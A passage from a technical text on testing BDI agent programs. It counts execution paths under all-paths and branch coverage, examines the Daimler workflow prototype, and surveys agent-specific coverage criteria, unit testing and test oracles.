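The number of paths is finite only because, after a failure, the interpreter excludes the plans it has already tried. Suppose a platform instead responded to failure by posting the goal again with every plan available. An agent with two plans of one action each, *a* and *b*, could then fail at *a* any number of times before succeeding. Each number of failures gives a different path, so all-paths coverage would require infinitely many tests. Winikoff and Cranefield take this as a reason to prefer the usual mechanism of excluding tried plans.

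The standard remedy is to limit the length of the paths. If the agent may make at most ten attempts, the two-action program has 3,070 paths, compared with six when the interpreter doesn't retry failed plans. The tests then provide no evidence about what would happen on an eleventh attempt.

Even on a platform that crosses plans off, a programmer can create an infinite tree by writing a plan that posts its own goal, because each posting starts with a full set of plans. This is a natural way to write a loop. For example, a robot might reach a door by taking one step and then posting "reach the door" again. Winikoff and Cranefield analysed a goal with only two plans, one that performs an action and posts the goal again and one that performs a single action. They counted about 3.8 × 10¹³ paths of up to 62 actions, the length of the longest path in the 21-goal tree. That is more paths than the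 21-goal tree has.

### Would an ordinary program do any better?

All-paths coverage may be too demanding for any program to meet. To check, Winikoff and Cranefield counted paths in procedural programs made of statements, sequences and choices, again without loops. They compared the BDI program with procedural programs that had as many statements as it had actions.

For a given number of statements, the ordinary program with the most paths is a sequence of three-way choices. This program has 3^(m/3) paths when the number of statements, *m*, is a multiple of three and at least six. With 62 statements, the maximum is just under 7 billion paths, and the BDI program of the same size has about 3,500 times as many. With 363 statements, the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁷, compared with 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ for the BDI program.

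Few programs come near the maximum number of paths. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is 4.4.

One possible objection is that these programs could not recover from errors, whereas many programming languages provide exception handlers. Winikoff repeated the comparison in 2017 with exceptions included. BDI programs still had more paths, even when compared with contrived programs made of deeply nested handlers.

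The comparison supports the claim that BDI programs are harder to test than ordinary programs of the same size. But ordinary programs can also be untestable by this criterion, since nobody could run 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ tests. A developer who gave up BDI agents for that reason could therefore still have far too many paths to test.

### What follows for testing a whole agent

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that it is not feasible to assure a BDI system by testing it as a whole. Failed paths are a particular problem because they outnumber successful ones but occur so rarely in normal runs that a tester will seldom reach them. In the 2008 version, Winikoff and Cranefield say more bluntly that BDI systems are testable to the extent that they "refrain from exploiting the BDI representation and its features".

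Those features are also the reason for using BDI agents. Switching off failure handling would reduce the smallest suite in the table to 742 tests, but the agent would then give up when its first plan failed. *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions*, by Yao, Logan and Thangarajah, cites the large behaviour space and notes that the same mechanism can make agents robust. To reduce the effort an agent wastes on plans it later abandons, the paper proposes a scheduler that first checks whether another of the agent's intentions could remove the obstacle, for instance by moving the robot to where the blocked plan needs it. If no intention can make progress, the agent still falls back on alternative plans. This may make retries less common, but a complete test suite would still have to include them.

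The conclusion about whole-system testing is sound if every path needs its own test, but that assumption is the weakest part of the argument. In 112 of the go-home agent's 165 paths, the agent tries to cycle after another plan has failed. Most of these paths would reveal that the bicycle is still at the office, and a tester needs only one of them. Winikoff himself later described all-paths coverage as overly conservative, and branch coverage would need fewer than 150 tests for the 21-goal tree. But *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) also repeats the argument that agents are more likely than traditional software to be affected by their history, which favours all-paths coverage.

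The 2014 analysis leaves open whether the behaviour space has patterns testers could use. Failure handling follows a fixed rule, so many paths may be near-duplicates that differ only in the order of failures. To safely skip one of two such paths, a tester would have to show that both leave the agent and its surroundings in the same state, including details the programmer forgot to put in any context condition, such as where the bicycle is.

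## Choosing a weaker coverage criterion

Branch coverage is weaker than all-paths coverage because the tests need not cover every combination of outcomes from different choices. In 2016 Winikoff calculated that branch coverage takes fewer than 5,000 tests for each of the four uniform trees from the all-paths analysis.

### Counting edges instead of paths

Winikoff turns each program into a graph with two exits, one for success and one for failure. A single action has one edge to each exit. In a plan, the success exit of one step leads to the next step, while the failure exit leads out of the plan. When a plan for a goal fails, its failure exit leads to a new choice among the plans the agent has not yet tried. Winikoff then looks for the smallest number of routes from start to finish that together use every edge.

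In the smallest tree with a choice, where the two plans *a* and *b* have one action each, the six paths use these edges:

| Path | What happens | Edge that only this path uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* succeeds | Success of *a* as first choice |
| 2 | *a* fails, *b* succeeds | Success of *b* after *a* |
| 3 | *a* fails, *b* fails | Failure of *b* after *a* |
| 4 | *b* succeeds | Success of *b* as first choice |
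| 5 | *b* fails, *a* succeeds | Success of *a* after *b* |
| 6 | *b* fails, *a* fails | Failure of *a* after *b* |

Every path has an edge to itself, so the smallest covering set contains all six and branch coverage saves nothing.

This happens because Winikoff's graph contains *b* twice, once as the first choice and once as the fallback after *a*, although the programmer wrote it only once. A coverage tool that works from the source code could report full coverage after two tests, one in which *a* fails and *b* succeeds and one in which *b* fails and *a* succeeds. By then each plan has been tried first, and each action has both succeeded and failed. Developers who report branch coverage for a BDI agent should say which graph they measured it on.

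A weaker criterion starts to reduce the number of tests when a plan has several sub-goals in a row. Suppose the rover in the nuclear waste store has a plan with two sub-goals. It must first reach a waypoint, by either the main aisle or a low side passage, and then take a radiation reading, with either a sensor on its mast or another near the floor. If each of these four options is a plan with one action, each sub-goal can succeed in four ways and fail in two.

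All-paths coverage needs 26 tests. The rover never reaches the waypoint in two of them, and the other 24 combine each of the four ways of reaching it with each of the six paths through the second sub-goal. Branch coverage needs only eight tests. The rover still fails the first sub-goal in two of them, but six are enough for the rest because each way of reaching the waypoint has to occur with at least one path through the second sub-goal rather than all six.

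Winikoff's equations generalise this. Write *p* for the number of tests a program needs, of which *y* end in success and *n* in failure:

```
single action:            p = 2,  y = 1,  n = 1
A followed by B:          p = n(A) + max( y(A), p(B) )
goal with several plans:  p = sum over each plan i of
                              y(i) + max( n(i), p(goal without i) )
```

A goal with one plan left needs the same tests as that plan. For the rover, the second line gives 2 + max(4, 6) = 8. The all-paths formulas multiply the counts for successive sub-goals, whereas these equations take the larger of two numbers and add. The difference grows quickly with depth. For trees with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and one action between sub-goals, the two criteria need these numbers of tests:

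| Layers of goals | All-paths coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2,946 | 22 |
| 3 | About 24.6 trillion | 78 |
| 4 | About 6 × 10⁵² | 286 |

### The results for the four trees

Winikoff published two sets of figures, and the 2017 set is roughly twice as high:

| Goals | Plans per goal | Actions | Tests (2016) | Tests (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 62 | 78 | 141 |
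| 91 | 3 | 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 |
| 259 | 2 | 776 | 808 | 1,585 |
| 157 | 3 | 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 |

Either set is feasible. At one test a minute, 10,777 tests take about seven and a half days. But these are minimum sizes, and a tester can reach them only by choosing every test well and making particular actions fail at particular moments.

The 2017 abstract does not explain why the numbers rose. The 2016 equations give exactly the four higher figures if each choice of plan has an extra edge for the case where none of the remaining plans is applicable. The smallest tree would then need nine tests instead of six, because the agent might have no applicable plan at the start, after *a* fails or after *b* fails. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with a note in Winikoff's longer 2016 paper that the analysis considers both relevant and applicable plans. A tester whose agent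 can run out of applicable plans would still be wise to allow for the higher figures.

Winikoff also reports that disabling failure handling does not significantly reduce the number of tests. This is surprising because failure handling accounts for nearly all paths in the all-paths analysis. The result holds best for trees with two plans per goal. If a failed plan ends its goal, the 2016 equations give 64 tests instead of 78 for the first tree and 778 instead of 808 for the third. With three plans per goal, the drop is larger, from 2,961 to 378 and from 4,767 to 642, but still far smaller than the drop in all-paths tests.

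Without retries, a run ends at its first failure, so each action's failure needs its own test and the total number of tests is close to the number of actions. Retries let one test include several failures. A developer therefore has little reason to remove failure handling to make branch coverage easier, since branch coverage was already feasible.

### How much of the agent's history matters

Winikoff calls branch coverage optimistic. He quotes Paul Jorgensen's textbook, which calls it "the generally accepted minimum", a description that also applies to ordinary software. Agents may need more, he argues, because their environment usually isn't reset between tasks, so an agent's earlier actions can determine whether a later plan works, as with the misplaced bicycle. Of the criteria he compares, only all-paths coverage requires testing every sequence.

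The argument shows that history can matter, but not that every difference in history does. Winikoff says only that agents "might be more likely" than traditional software to be affected, and he bases this on the kind of environment agents operate in, not on fault counts from real agents. Ordinary programs that write to a database or control a machine also leave changes behind.

Branch coverage on Winikoff's graph already includes part of the history, because the graph has a separate copy of each plan for every order in which other plans for the same goal can fail first. If all three plans stay applicable, the go-home agent needs 37 tests instead of 165, by his equations. In 20 of the 37, the agent tries to cycle after another plan has failed. These tests would expose the bicycle left at the office if the simulated bicycle stays where the agent left it.

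The graph does not separate runs by *how* the agent achieved an earlier sub-goal, and it also merges failures at different steps of the same plan. Faults can hide in both places. Suppose the rover has to fold its mast to get through the low side passage, and the programmer forgot to add a step that raises it again. If the rover then uses the mast sensor, the sensor returns a value, the action succeeds and the rover logs a reading from the wrong height. The following eight tests satisfy branch coverage:

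| Test | Reaching the waypoint | Taking the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aisle fails, passage fails | – |
| 2 | Passage fails, aisle fails | – |
| 3 | Aisle succeeds | Mast sensor succeeds |
| 4 | Passage fails, aisle succeeds | Floor sensor fails, mast sensor succeeds |
| 5 | Passage succeeds | Floor sensor succeeds |
| 6 | Aisle fails, passage succeeds | Mast sensor fails, floor sensor succeeds |
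| 7 | Aisle succeeds | Mast sensor fails, floor sensor fails |
| 8 | Aisle succeeds | Floor sensor fails, mast sensor fails |

The mast sensor returns a reading only in tests 3 and 4, and the rover arrives by the main aisle in both. Four of the 26 paths would produce the bad reading, but the suite contains none of them.

One extra test, with the passage followed by the mast sensor, would be enough to produce it, but it is hard to know which test to add. A reviewer can look for plans that change something another plan relies on. The position of the mast is a fairly obvious candidate, but the location of the bicycle is less obvious because no plan mentions it. The best argument for all-paths coverage is that it does not depend on anyone guessing which parts of the history matter. But nobody can run trillions of tests, so a tester of a large agent has to guess. A sensible approach is to treat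 branch coverage as a minimum and spend the remaining effort on combinations of plans that use the same equipment, place or resource.

Developers of other agents often test far less than that minimum. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined existing tests for the code that surrounds the language model in modern agent systems. Of 98 branch conditions that control the order of an agent's work, the tests exercised every outcome of only 14 and no outcome of 62. Coverage was higher for conditions that handle the agent's tools, with 63 of 165 fully covered. The least tested conditions do a job similar to plan selection, though these systems are not BDI programs.

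### Criteria made for agents

Branch coverage comes from ordinary programming. In 1999 Low, Chen and Rönnquist proposed criteria for BDI agents based on plans and on the nodes, or steps, inside them. The simplest versions require every plan (plan coverage) or every step (node coverage) to run at least once.

Both criteria need few tests. One run of the go-home agent can satisfy them together if the train plan and then the bus plan fail at their last steps and the agent cycles home. They can still find faults that nobody would notice by watching the agent. Zhang, Thangarajah and Padgham observed in 2007 that a plan the agent never uses probably indicates an error. Suppose a programmer adds the taxi plan but types its trigger as "get home" instead of "go home". The agent still gets home by train, bus or bicycle, so every test passes, and the only sign of the mistake is that no test has used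 the taxi plan.

A test suite can satisfy such criteria and still miss faults. In *Mutation Testing for Jason Agents*, Huang, Alexander and Clark made small deliberate changes to a Jason agent and ran a test set that met a combination of existing agent-based criteria. The tests failed to detect some of the altered versions. The study used only one agent and one test set, so it does not show how often this happens.

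Plan and node coverage concern a single agent, whereas interaction coverage concerns the messages that several agents exchange under a protocol, which sets out who may send what and when. Suppose the rover asks a door controller to open a door. The controller may refuse, or it may agree and later report success or failure. Coverage based on the protocol alone needs three conversations, one for each ending.

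A stricter version also covers the plans that send and receive the messages. If one of the controller's plans refuses because people are inside and another because the door has jammed, the tests should include both, even though the messages may be identical. The protocol can also supply part of the oracle. A monitoring agent can follow each conversation on a Petri net, a diagram that tracks how far the exchange has progressed, and flag any message that arrives out of turn. Testers can mark on the same diagram which parts their tests have reached, but none of these methods covers what the rover does between messages.

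A tester also has to choose the agent's starting beliefs for each test. Three beliefs affect the go-home agent's choice of plan: whether a train is imminent, whether it is raining and whether the agent has a bicycle. Their eight combinations are manageable, but each further yes/no belief doubles the number. A common compromise, pairwise coverage, requires that for any two beliefs, every combination of their values appears in some test. Four tests are enough for the go-home agent, and six are enough for ten yes/no beliefs.

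In one such set of four tests, the agent starts once with all three beliefs false and once with each pair true and the third false. The set doesn't include a dry evening when the agent has a bicycle and no train is due, so it would miss a fault that appears only then. Testing all eight combinations would fill that gap. But even a complete set of starting beliefs can miss the misplaced bicycle, because the agent has no belief about where the bicycle is. To cover cases the programmer didn't represent as beliefs, the tests would also have to vary the agent's surroundings.

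For agents built on language models, nobody can list all the paths in advance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes estimating their number with a formula that ecologists use for unseen species. If the tests have produced *d* different sequences of actions and tools, *f*₁ of them once and *f*₂ of them twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 40 sequences, 12 seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is 52 and coverage is 77%. If the next test produces a new sequence, coverage falls to 74%, because the estimated total rises faster than the number seen. The method would be risky for a BDI agent whose actions rarely fail. Its normal runs would soon repeat, and estimated coverage could be nearly complete while trillions of failure paths remained untested.

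The table compares the criteria. The test counts are the minimum for the go-home agent. The counts based on plans and paths assume that all three plans stay applicable.

| Criterion | What the tests must include | Fewest tests | A fault they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan coverage | Every plan runs | 1 | An error in a late step, if the plan always fails earlier |
| Node coverage | Every step of every plan runs | 1 | The misplaced bicycle, if each test starts at the office and its first plan works |
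| Branch coverage of the source code | Every plan goes first, and every action both succeeds and fails | 5 | The misplaced bicycle, if the agent always tries cycling first |
| Branch coverage on Winikoff's graph | The same outcomes again for each order in which other plans for the goal have failed | 37 | For the rover, a mast left folded by an earlier sub-goal |
| Interaction coverage | Every course a conversation can take; in the stricter version, also the plans behind the messages | Not applicable to a single agent | An error in a plan that sends and receives no messages |
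| Pairwise belief coverage | Every pair of starting values for two beliefs | 4 | An error that needs three particular values at once |
| All belief combinations | Every combination of starting values | 8 | The misplaced bicycle, if no plan fails during the tests |
| All-paths coverage | Every sequence of successful and failed actions | 165 | An error that appears only with particular data, such as one home address |

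## Whether the counts hold for real programs

The path counts come from formulas for trees in which every goal has the same number of plans. Real programs aren't that uniform, so Winikoff and Cranefield checked their analysis against a real platform and a real application.

The JACK experiment described earlier checked the counts on an agent platform and produced exactly the predicted 6 and 162 sequences. But Winikoff and Cranefield wrote both trees themselves and kept both plans for every goal always applicable, so the match is no evidence of how many real programs contain such trees.

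### The Daimler workflow

Real applications were hard to find because most reports on industrial BDI systems leave out the details of goals and plans. Winikoff and Cranefield chose a prototype from the car maker Daimler. *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes* (Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) describes the prototype, which guides a proposed design change through the company. Staff have to initiate, describe, evaluate and decide on the request, then implement the change.

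The prototype had 60 goals to achieve, on up to seven levels, with 85 plans and about 100 context variables, the beliefs that the context conditions refer to. Winikoff and Cranefield worked from a published diagram that shows 57 goals. It does not show how many actions each plan contains, so they tried one, two and four:

| Actions per plan | Successful, no failure handling | Failed, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failed, with failure handling |
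|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294,912 | 812,651 | 9.66 × 10¹¹ | 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 294,912 | 1,625,302 | 6.28 × 10¹⁵ | 8.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 294,912 | 3,250,604 | 2.98 × 10²⁰ | 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

With failure handling, even the smallest of these suites would take about 50 years to run at a thousand tests a second, and the largest would take 40 billion years.

These figures are still much lower than the uniform trees would suggest. With one action per plan, the workflow has 1.6 trillion paths, while the uniform tree with only 21 goals has 24.6 trillion. In the workflow, the upper goals divide into sub-goals, all of which the agent must achieve, and alternative plans exist only at the bottom. Failure handling therefore multiplies the paths on one level instead of every level.

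The published totals fit a tree in which only 16 goals have any choice of plan. Thirteen of them have two plans, two have three and one has four. Without failure handling, that gives 2¹³ × 3² × 4 = 294,912 successful paths. With failure handling and two actions per plan, a goal can succeed in 6 ways if it has two plans, 39 if it has three and 316 if it has four, which gives 6¹³ × 39² × 316, or about 6.28 × 10¹⁵, successful paths.

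Winikoff and Cranefield consider their figures underestimates because the real plans are more complicated and can contain branches of their own. But the figures with failure handling could also be far too high. Burmeister and colleagues explain how the agent chooses a plan, but not what it does when a plan fails. In their example, the goal of finding someone responsible for a request has different plans for three situations, which depend partly on whether the person who started the request has already taken the role. If only one plan fits each situation, the agent has no other plan to try when that one fails. The figures without failure handling would then apply, and a test suite would take less than an hour at a thousand tests a second.

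### What the developers found hard

Four people built and tested the prototype's process model in about three months. They ran ten scenarios, some ordinary and some that Daimler's existing system could not handle. These ten runs cover about 0.003% of the 294,912 successful paths.

The developers reported that testing took noticeably more effort as the model and the number of scenarios grew. A single model had to cover all ten scenarios, so the context conditions became more complex and depended more on one another. A big challenge was finding conditions that produced the right behaviour in every scenario. The developers asked for better dependency analysis and for automated simulation and testing.

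Winikoff and Cranefield cite this as evidence that the large behaviour space caused problems in practice. The developers' account only partly supports that, because they attribute the model's complexity "mainly" to dependencies rather than size. Changing a single yes/no variable could activate many goals, start some plans and skip other goals. Some plans also switched goals off and on again through settings that did not appear in the goal hierarchy. Dependencies like these could cause the same problem in a tree with few paths.

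Part of the extra testing was needed because the team had moved the model from the BDI platform Jadex to a commercial one, not because of the tree. The commercial platform treated context conditions and some other features differently, so the same model behaved differently.

### Simplifications that raise the count

The formulas treat every plan for a goal as applicable until the agent has tried it. In a real program, context conditions rule out many of these sequences. The go-home agent has 165 paths if all three plans stay applicable. On an evening when it rains throughout and no train is due, only the bus plan is available, and the agent has five paths, one where the plan succeeds and four where one of its four actions fails.

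Conditions on different goals can also depend on the same belief. If the urgency of a design change decides both who evaluates it and who approves it, the formulas multiply two choices that are really one. This dependence isn't visible in a tree that omits the context conditions.

The formulas also count two runs as different when the same plans fail in a different order. Sometimes the order matters, as with the bicycle left at the office, but often it doesn't. If it never mattered, a tester could merge all runs that differ only in the order of failed attempts at the same goal. This would reduce the 21-goal tree from 24.6 trillion paths to about 3.8 trillion, and the 91-goal tree, with three plans per goal, from 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ to about 9 × 10⁹³. Even after these large reductions, neither test suite would be feasible.

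### Simplifications that lower the count

The assumption that plans stay applicable also leaves out paths in which an agent fails before it has tried every plan. The go-home agent can always try the bus, but after the bus plan fails it may find that no train is due and that it is raining. Including every such early failure adds 44 paths to the 165.

This assumption also makes the agent look more reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how often the top goal of the 91-goal tree fails if each action independently has a 5% chance of failing. It fails 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it. If there is also a 5% chance, each time the agent looks for a plan, that none is applicable, the failure rate with failure handling rises to 12.8%. Failed runs may therefore be much more common than the simpler model suggests.

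The count leaves out data. If each of the Daimler prototype's 100 or so context variables had only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Many of these would lead to the same behaviour, but a tester would need a reason to assume that they did.

The count also omits concurrency, although the Daimler platform can run independent parts of the process in parallel. The prototype had ten maintain goals, which require a condition to stay true. One of them monitors the expected finishing date and starts a plan if the process is going to miss its deadline. Such a plan could start at many points in the process, none of which the count includes.

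These omissions don't predictably cancel out. The formulas probably overcount paths for a sequential agent with strict context conditions and undercount them for an agent that pursues several goals at once and reacts to changing data.

### Limits on failures and loops

For the 91-goal tree (*j* = *k* = *d* = 3), even a limit of one failure in every ten actions leaves too many paths to test. Looser limits help still less:

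| Largest share of actions that fail | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 20% | 6.7 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 30% | 2.7 × 10⁹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁹⁶ |
| No limit | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

A 10% limit works much better on the two-layer tree with two plans per goal and two sub-goals per plan, where it cuts the number of paths from 2,946 to 40.

Real trees may also contain loops, which the uniform trees exclude. A path count for a program with loops means little unless the tester also states the limit on run length. The small looping program described earlier, in which one of two plans posts the goal again, has about 1.9 × 10⁷⁶ successful paths if a run may contain up to 363 actions. The 91-goal tree, whose longest path Winikoff and Cranefield also put at 363 actions, has more paths, but the looping program has only two plans. When they added one more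 action to each plan, the number fell to about 1.3 × 10⁶⁴ for runs of up to 362 actions, because each pass through the loop used more of the permitted length.

### Ordinary programs of the same size

Under all-paths coverage, the uniform trees have more paths than any loop-free ordinary program of the same size. The gap is widest at 627 statements or actions, where the ordinary program has at most 5.2 × 10⁹⁹ paths and the BDI program has 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵.

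The claim that BDI programs have more paths than even the worst ordinary program of their size holds for the uniform trees but fails for the Daimler workflow, the one industrial example. If each of the workflow's 85 plans had four actions, it would contain 340 actions. An ordinary program with 340 statements can have about 10⁵⁴ paths, far more than the workflow's 1.3 × 10²¹. An average ordinary program of that size would have far fewer than 10⁵⁴, so this doesn't show that the workflow is easier to test than typical code.

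Under branch coverage, the numbers of tests needed for BDI programs and ordinary programs are closer. Without exception handlers, an ordinary program never needs more tests than it has statements. With handlers, the maximum for 62 statements rises to 1,892, but only for a program made of deeply nested handlers around single statements, which Winikoff considered unrealistic. Studies of object-oriented programs had found that between 0.25% and 1% of statements were exception handlers, so he set the number of handlers at 1% of statements, rounded up.

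His 2017 results use the higher of the two sets of branch-coverage figures for BDI programs. The version of his 2016 paper in *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (Baldoni, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gives both sets and confirms that only the higher set allows for an agent running out of applicable plans.

| Actions or statements | Plans per goal | BDI program, lower figure | BDI program, higher figure | Ordinary program, 1% handlers |
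|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2 | 78 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 3 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 2 | 808 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 3 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

Using the higher figures, the BDI program needs more tests in every case but the one with 776 actions, where the ordinary program needs more than four times as many as the BDI program. An ordinary program needs roughly as many tests as its number of statements times its number of handlers plus one, so the count grows quickly with program size. The 776-action tree is the largest of the four, but it has only two plans per goal, which keeps the BDI program's count low.

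With the lower figures, the BDI program needs more tests in only two cases, both with three plans per goal. The result therefore depends on how many alternative plans each goal has and whether the agent can run out of them.

Winikoff's method also favours BDI programs. He assumes that an agent's tester can set each condition independently during a run, because the environment keeps changing. For ordinary programs, he allows for the worst case, in which all the tests of one part follow the same route through the next. If testers had less control over the agent's environment, the BDI counts would rise.

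A deeper problem is that programs of equal size may do unequal amounts of work. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016) modelled a robot's code as a BDI agent with 12 plans. The agent had one-twentieth as many statements as the code. If that ratio applied generally, the fair comparison for a 62-action agent would be an ordinary program with 1,240 statements, which could need about 17,000 tests for branch coverage instead of 122. This is a single example, and the agent was a model for generating tests, so it could leave out details that the robot needed. But it is a good reason not to treat the comparison as advice to rewrite an agent in ordinary code.

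### Few later measurements

In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield called for counts from a range of applications, and in 2016 Winikoff still listed real programs as future work. Very few measurements seem to have followed. The Daimler workflow still appears to be the only industrial BDI program with a published path count.

One likely reason is that there are few programs to measure. Logan's *Future Directions in Agent Programming* cites a 2014 survey in which only 10% of mature agent applications clearly used a BDI platform. Companies also have little reason to publish their plan libraries.

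In *Agents are More Complex than Other Software*, Zanbar and Kaminka applied standard source-code metrics to hundreds of projects and found that agent software differed clearly from other software of comparable size. Their study covers agents in general and does not count paths.

*Design Principles and Mobile Robot Performance in Jason* discusses similar metrics for Jason programs and finds no widespread use of them for the plans inside an agent. One of these metrics, cyclomatic complexity, is calculated from the nodes and edges of a program's control graph. It rises steadily as a program gains choices, but the number of paths can double with each added choice. Even routine use of the metric would therefore not show how many paths real agents have.

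### Estimating the count for another program

A developer can do better than look up the nearest uniform tree. Winikoff and Cranefield also derived equations for trees of any shape. For a tree without loops, they reduce to a few rules, where S is the number of successful paths and F the number of failed ones:

```
single action:          S = 1
                        F = 1

A followed by B:        S = S(A) × S(B)
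                        F = F(A) + S(A) × F(B)

goal with two plans:    S = S1 × (1 + F2) + S2 × (1 + F1)
                        F = 2 × F1 × F2

goal with three plans:  S = S1 × (1 + F2 + F3 + 2 × F2 × F3)
                            + the same for plans 2 and 3
                        F = 6 × F1 × F2 × F3
```

For the go-home agent, the train and bus plans each contribute 14 successful paths and the bicycle plan contributes 41, which gives the 69 found by hand. With more plans, the bracket has one term for each group of other plans that can fail first. Each term is the product of those plans' F values and the number of orders in which the plans can fail.

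The procedure is as follows:

1. List the plans for each goal, with their actions and sub-goals in order. Include choices inside a plan, such as "if" statements, because each one adds paths.
2. Mark plans that can never replace one another. If two plans depend on a belief that cannot change while the agent pursues the goal, such as which country a customer lives in, add their S values together and their F values together. "Raining" and "not raining" don't qualify, because the rain may stop between attempts.
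3. Replace each loop with a fixed number of rounds and record that number.
4. Start with the lowest plans and apply the rules upwards. A short script is safer than a spreadsheet because the numbers soon exceed what ordinary spreadsheet cells store exactly.
5. Calculate a second total without failure handling, adding the S values of a goal's plans together and their F values together. Use this as the main figure if the platform does not retry failed plans.
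6. Choose a small part of the tree, replace its actions with stubs that succeed or fail on command, and run every combination. If the platform produces a different number of sequences from the calculation, find out why before trusting the larger total.

If the total with failure handling is a few thousand, the developer can consider running every path in a simulator. If even the total without it runs to billions, writing context conditions carefully is unlikely to make all-paths coverage feasible. For cases between these two, such as the Daimler workflow, the most useful next step is to find out which plans can actually follow one another after a failure. The developer should also list the maintain goals and anything that runs in parallel, since the rules leave both out.

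## Testing the parts of an agent and checking the tests

The 21-goal tree has 24.6 trillion paths, but a developer can test its parts separately with 250 tests. Stubs that succeed or fail on command replace everything below the part under test. Each of the 42 plans needs one test in which every step succeeds and one for each step that can fail, for a total of 124 tests. Each of the 21 goals has two plans. When stubs replace those plans, each goal has six paths, the same as the smallest tree, so the goals need another 126 tests.

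This saving depends on a part behaving the same regardless of what happened before it started. The misplaced bicycle shows that it may not. Testing the parts is still worthwhile because it finds many faults with little effort and a developer can finish it.

### Choosing the unit

Zhang and colleagues built a tool for JACK that tests plans and events, including the events that represent goals. It runs the real lower-level plans instead of stubs, so it tests a plan only after testing the plans that its sub-goals depend on. When plans call one another in a cycle, no such order exists, so the tool treats the cycle as one unit and checks that it occurs and that it ends within a set number of rounds.

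In *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker test modules, which are named groups of goals, plans or rules that the agent enters and later leaves. They consider single goals, plans and rules too small to test individually, because tests for every rule would be longer than the program and would not focus on the failures that matter.

The disagreement may partly reflect the languages they use. Koeman and colleagues work with GOAL, in which a programmer writes rules of the form "if condition then action", with at most one action on the environment in each rule. A JACK or Jason plan can have a dozen steps and sub-goals, so there is more in it to test. It is reasonable to test a plan separately if it has several steps, a goal if it has more than one plan, and a module if several short rules produce the behaviour together. Rules that derive one belief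 from another need only a table of inputs and expected results. If the agent's beliefs are in Prolog, a logic programming language, existing Prolog test tools can run these tests.

### What usually goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues name mistakes in context conditions as a common cause of error. A condition should be true in at least one situation and false in at least one other, since otherwise the plan is unusable or the condition is pointless. The table lists faults that a tester can look for in almost any BDI program:

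| Unit | Fault | Example | Sign of it in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rule | Wrong threshold | The rover believes a 24% charge is plenty | The derived belief differs from the table |
| Plan | Context condition too narrow | The taxi plan requires a bicycle | The plan is not applicable when it should be |
| Plan | Context condition too broad | The bicycle plan omits the rain check | The plan is applicable on a wet evening |
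| Plan | Missing sub-goal | The rover arrives but never posts "take a reading" | The expected event never appears |
| Goal | No plan for some situation | The bus plan applies only on weekdays | On a wet Sunday with no train, no plan applies |
| Goal | Unintended overlap | Two plans respond to a low battery | More plans apply than the designer expected |
| Circle of plans | No way out | A robot keeps stepping towards a locked door | The rounds exceed the limit |
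| Module | Duplicate goal | The rover holds goals to visit two waypoints at once | A condition that forbids this fails |

Figures on how common such faults are come mostly from students' programs. In *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, Winikoff (2014) used more than 7,300 tests to examine 55 programs that first-year students wrote for an agent that delivers coloured blocks in a given order. Four programs did not run, and only ten of the other 51 had no bugs.

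Koeman and colleagues later tested 20 programs from this collection and counted 102 failures, of which 40 concerned actions, 33 percepts and 29 goals. They recommend checking belief updates before anything else, because even a plan with a correct context condition runs at the wrong time if the agent hasn't updated its beliefs from its percepts.

### Comparing the code with its design

Once the tester has chosen a unit, the test needs an oracle, which Zhang and colleagues take from the design. In Prometheus, a method for designing agent systems, the designer records which event triggers each plan, which events the plan posts and which variables it uses. Their tool generates inputs from this record, runs the unit and compares the events that occur with those in the design.

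To choose inputs, the tool divides each variable's range into classes of values that the program should treat alike. In the bookstore example, a stock level whose valid range is 0 to 200 has five classes: below 0, exactly 0, between 0 and 200, exactly 200 and above 200. Together with the classes for price, book name and supplier, these make 120 combinations. A selection method like the pairwise coverage described earlier reduces them to 24.

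They then planted every type of fault on their list in the bookstore's stock-managing agent. One plan was supposed to post a sub-goal to look for another supplier if a customer urgently needed a book and had ordered fewer than 100 copies. They changed "fewer than 100" to "fewer than 0", so the plan never posted the sub-goal. The tool reported the missing event, listed the inputs it had tried and prompted the tester for any others that might produce it. It found all the planted faults, but its designers had built it to find those types.

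*Model-Based Test Oracle Generation for Automated Unit Testing of Agent Systems* (Padgham, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence, from tests of 14 agent systems without planted faults. The paper's oracle raised over 400 issues, and more than 70% of them indicated real problems in the design or code. Fourteen of the oracle's 19 checks found at least one fault, and the faults covered eight of the 11 types the researchers had expected.

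A false alarm rate below 30% is tolerable if each alarm takes a few minutes to check. The result may not carry over to industrial programs, though. According to Winikoff, 13 of the 14 systems were students' solutions to the same gold-hunting exercise, and a research assistant wrote the other. The 70% also covers only the issues the oracle raised, so it doesn't show how many faults the oracle missed.

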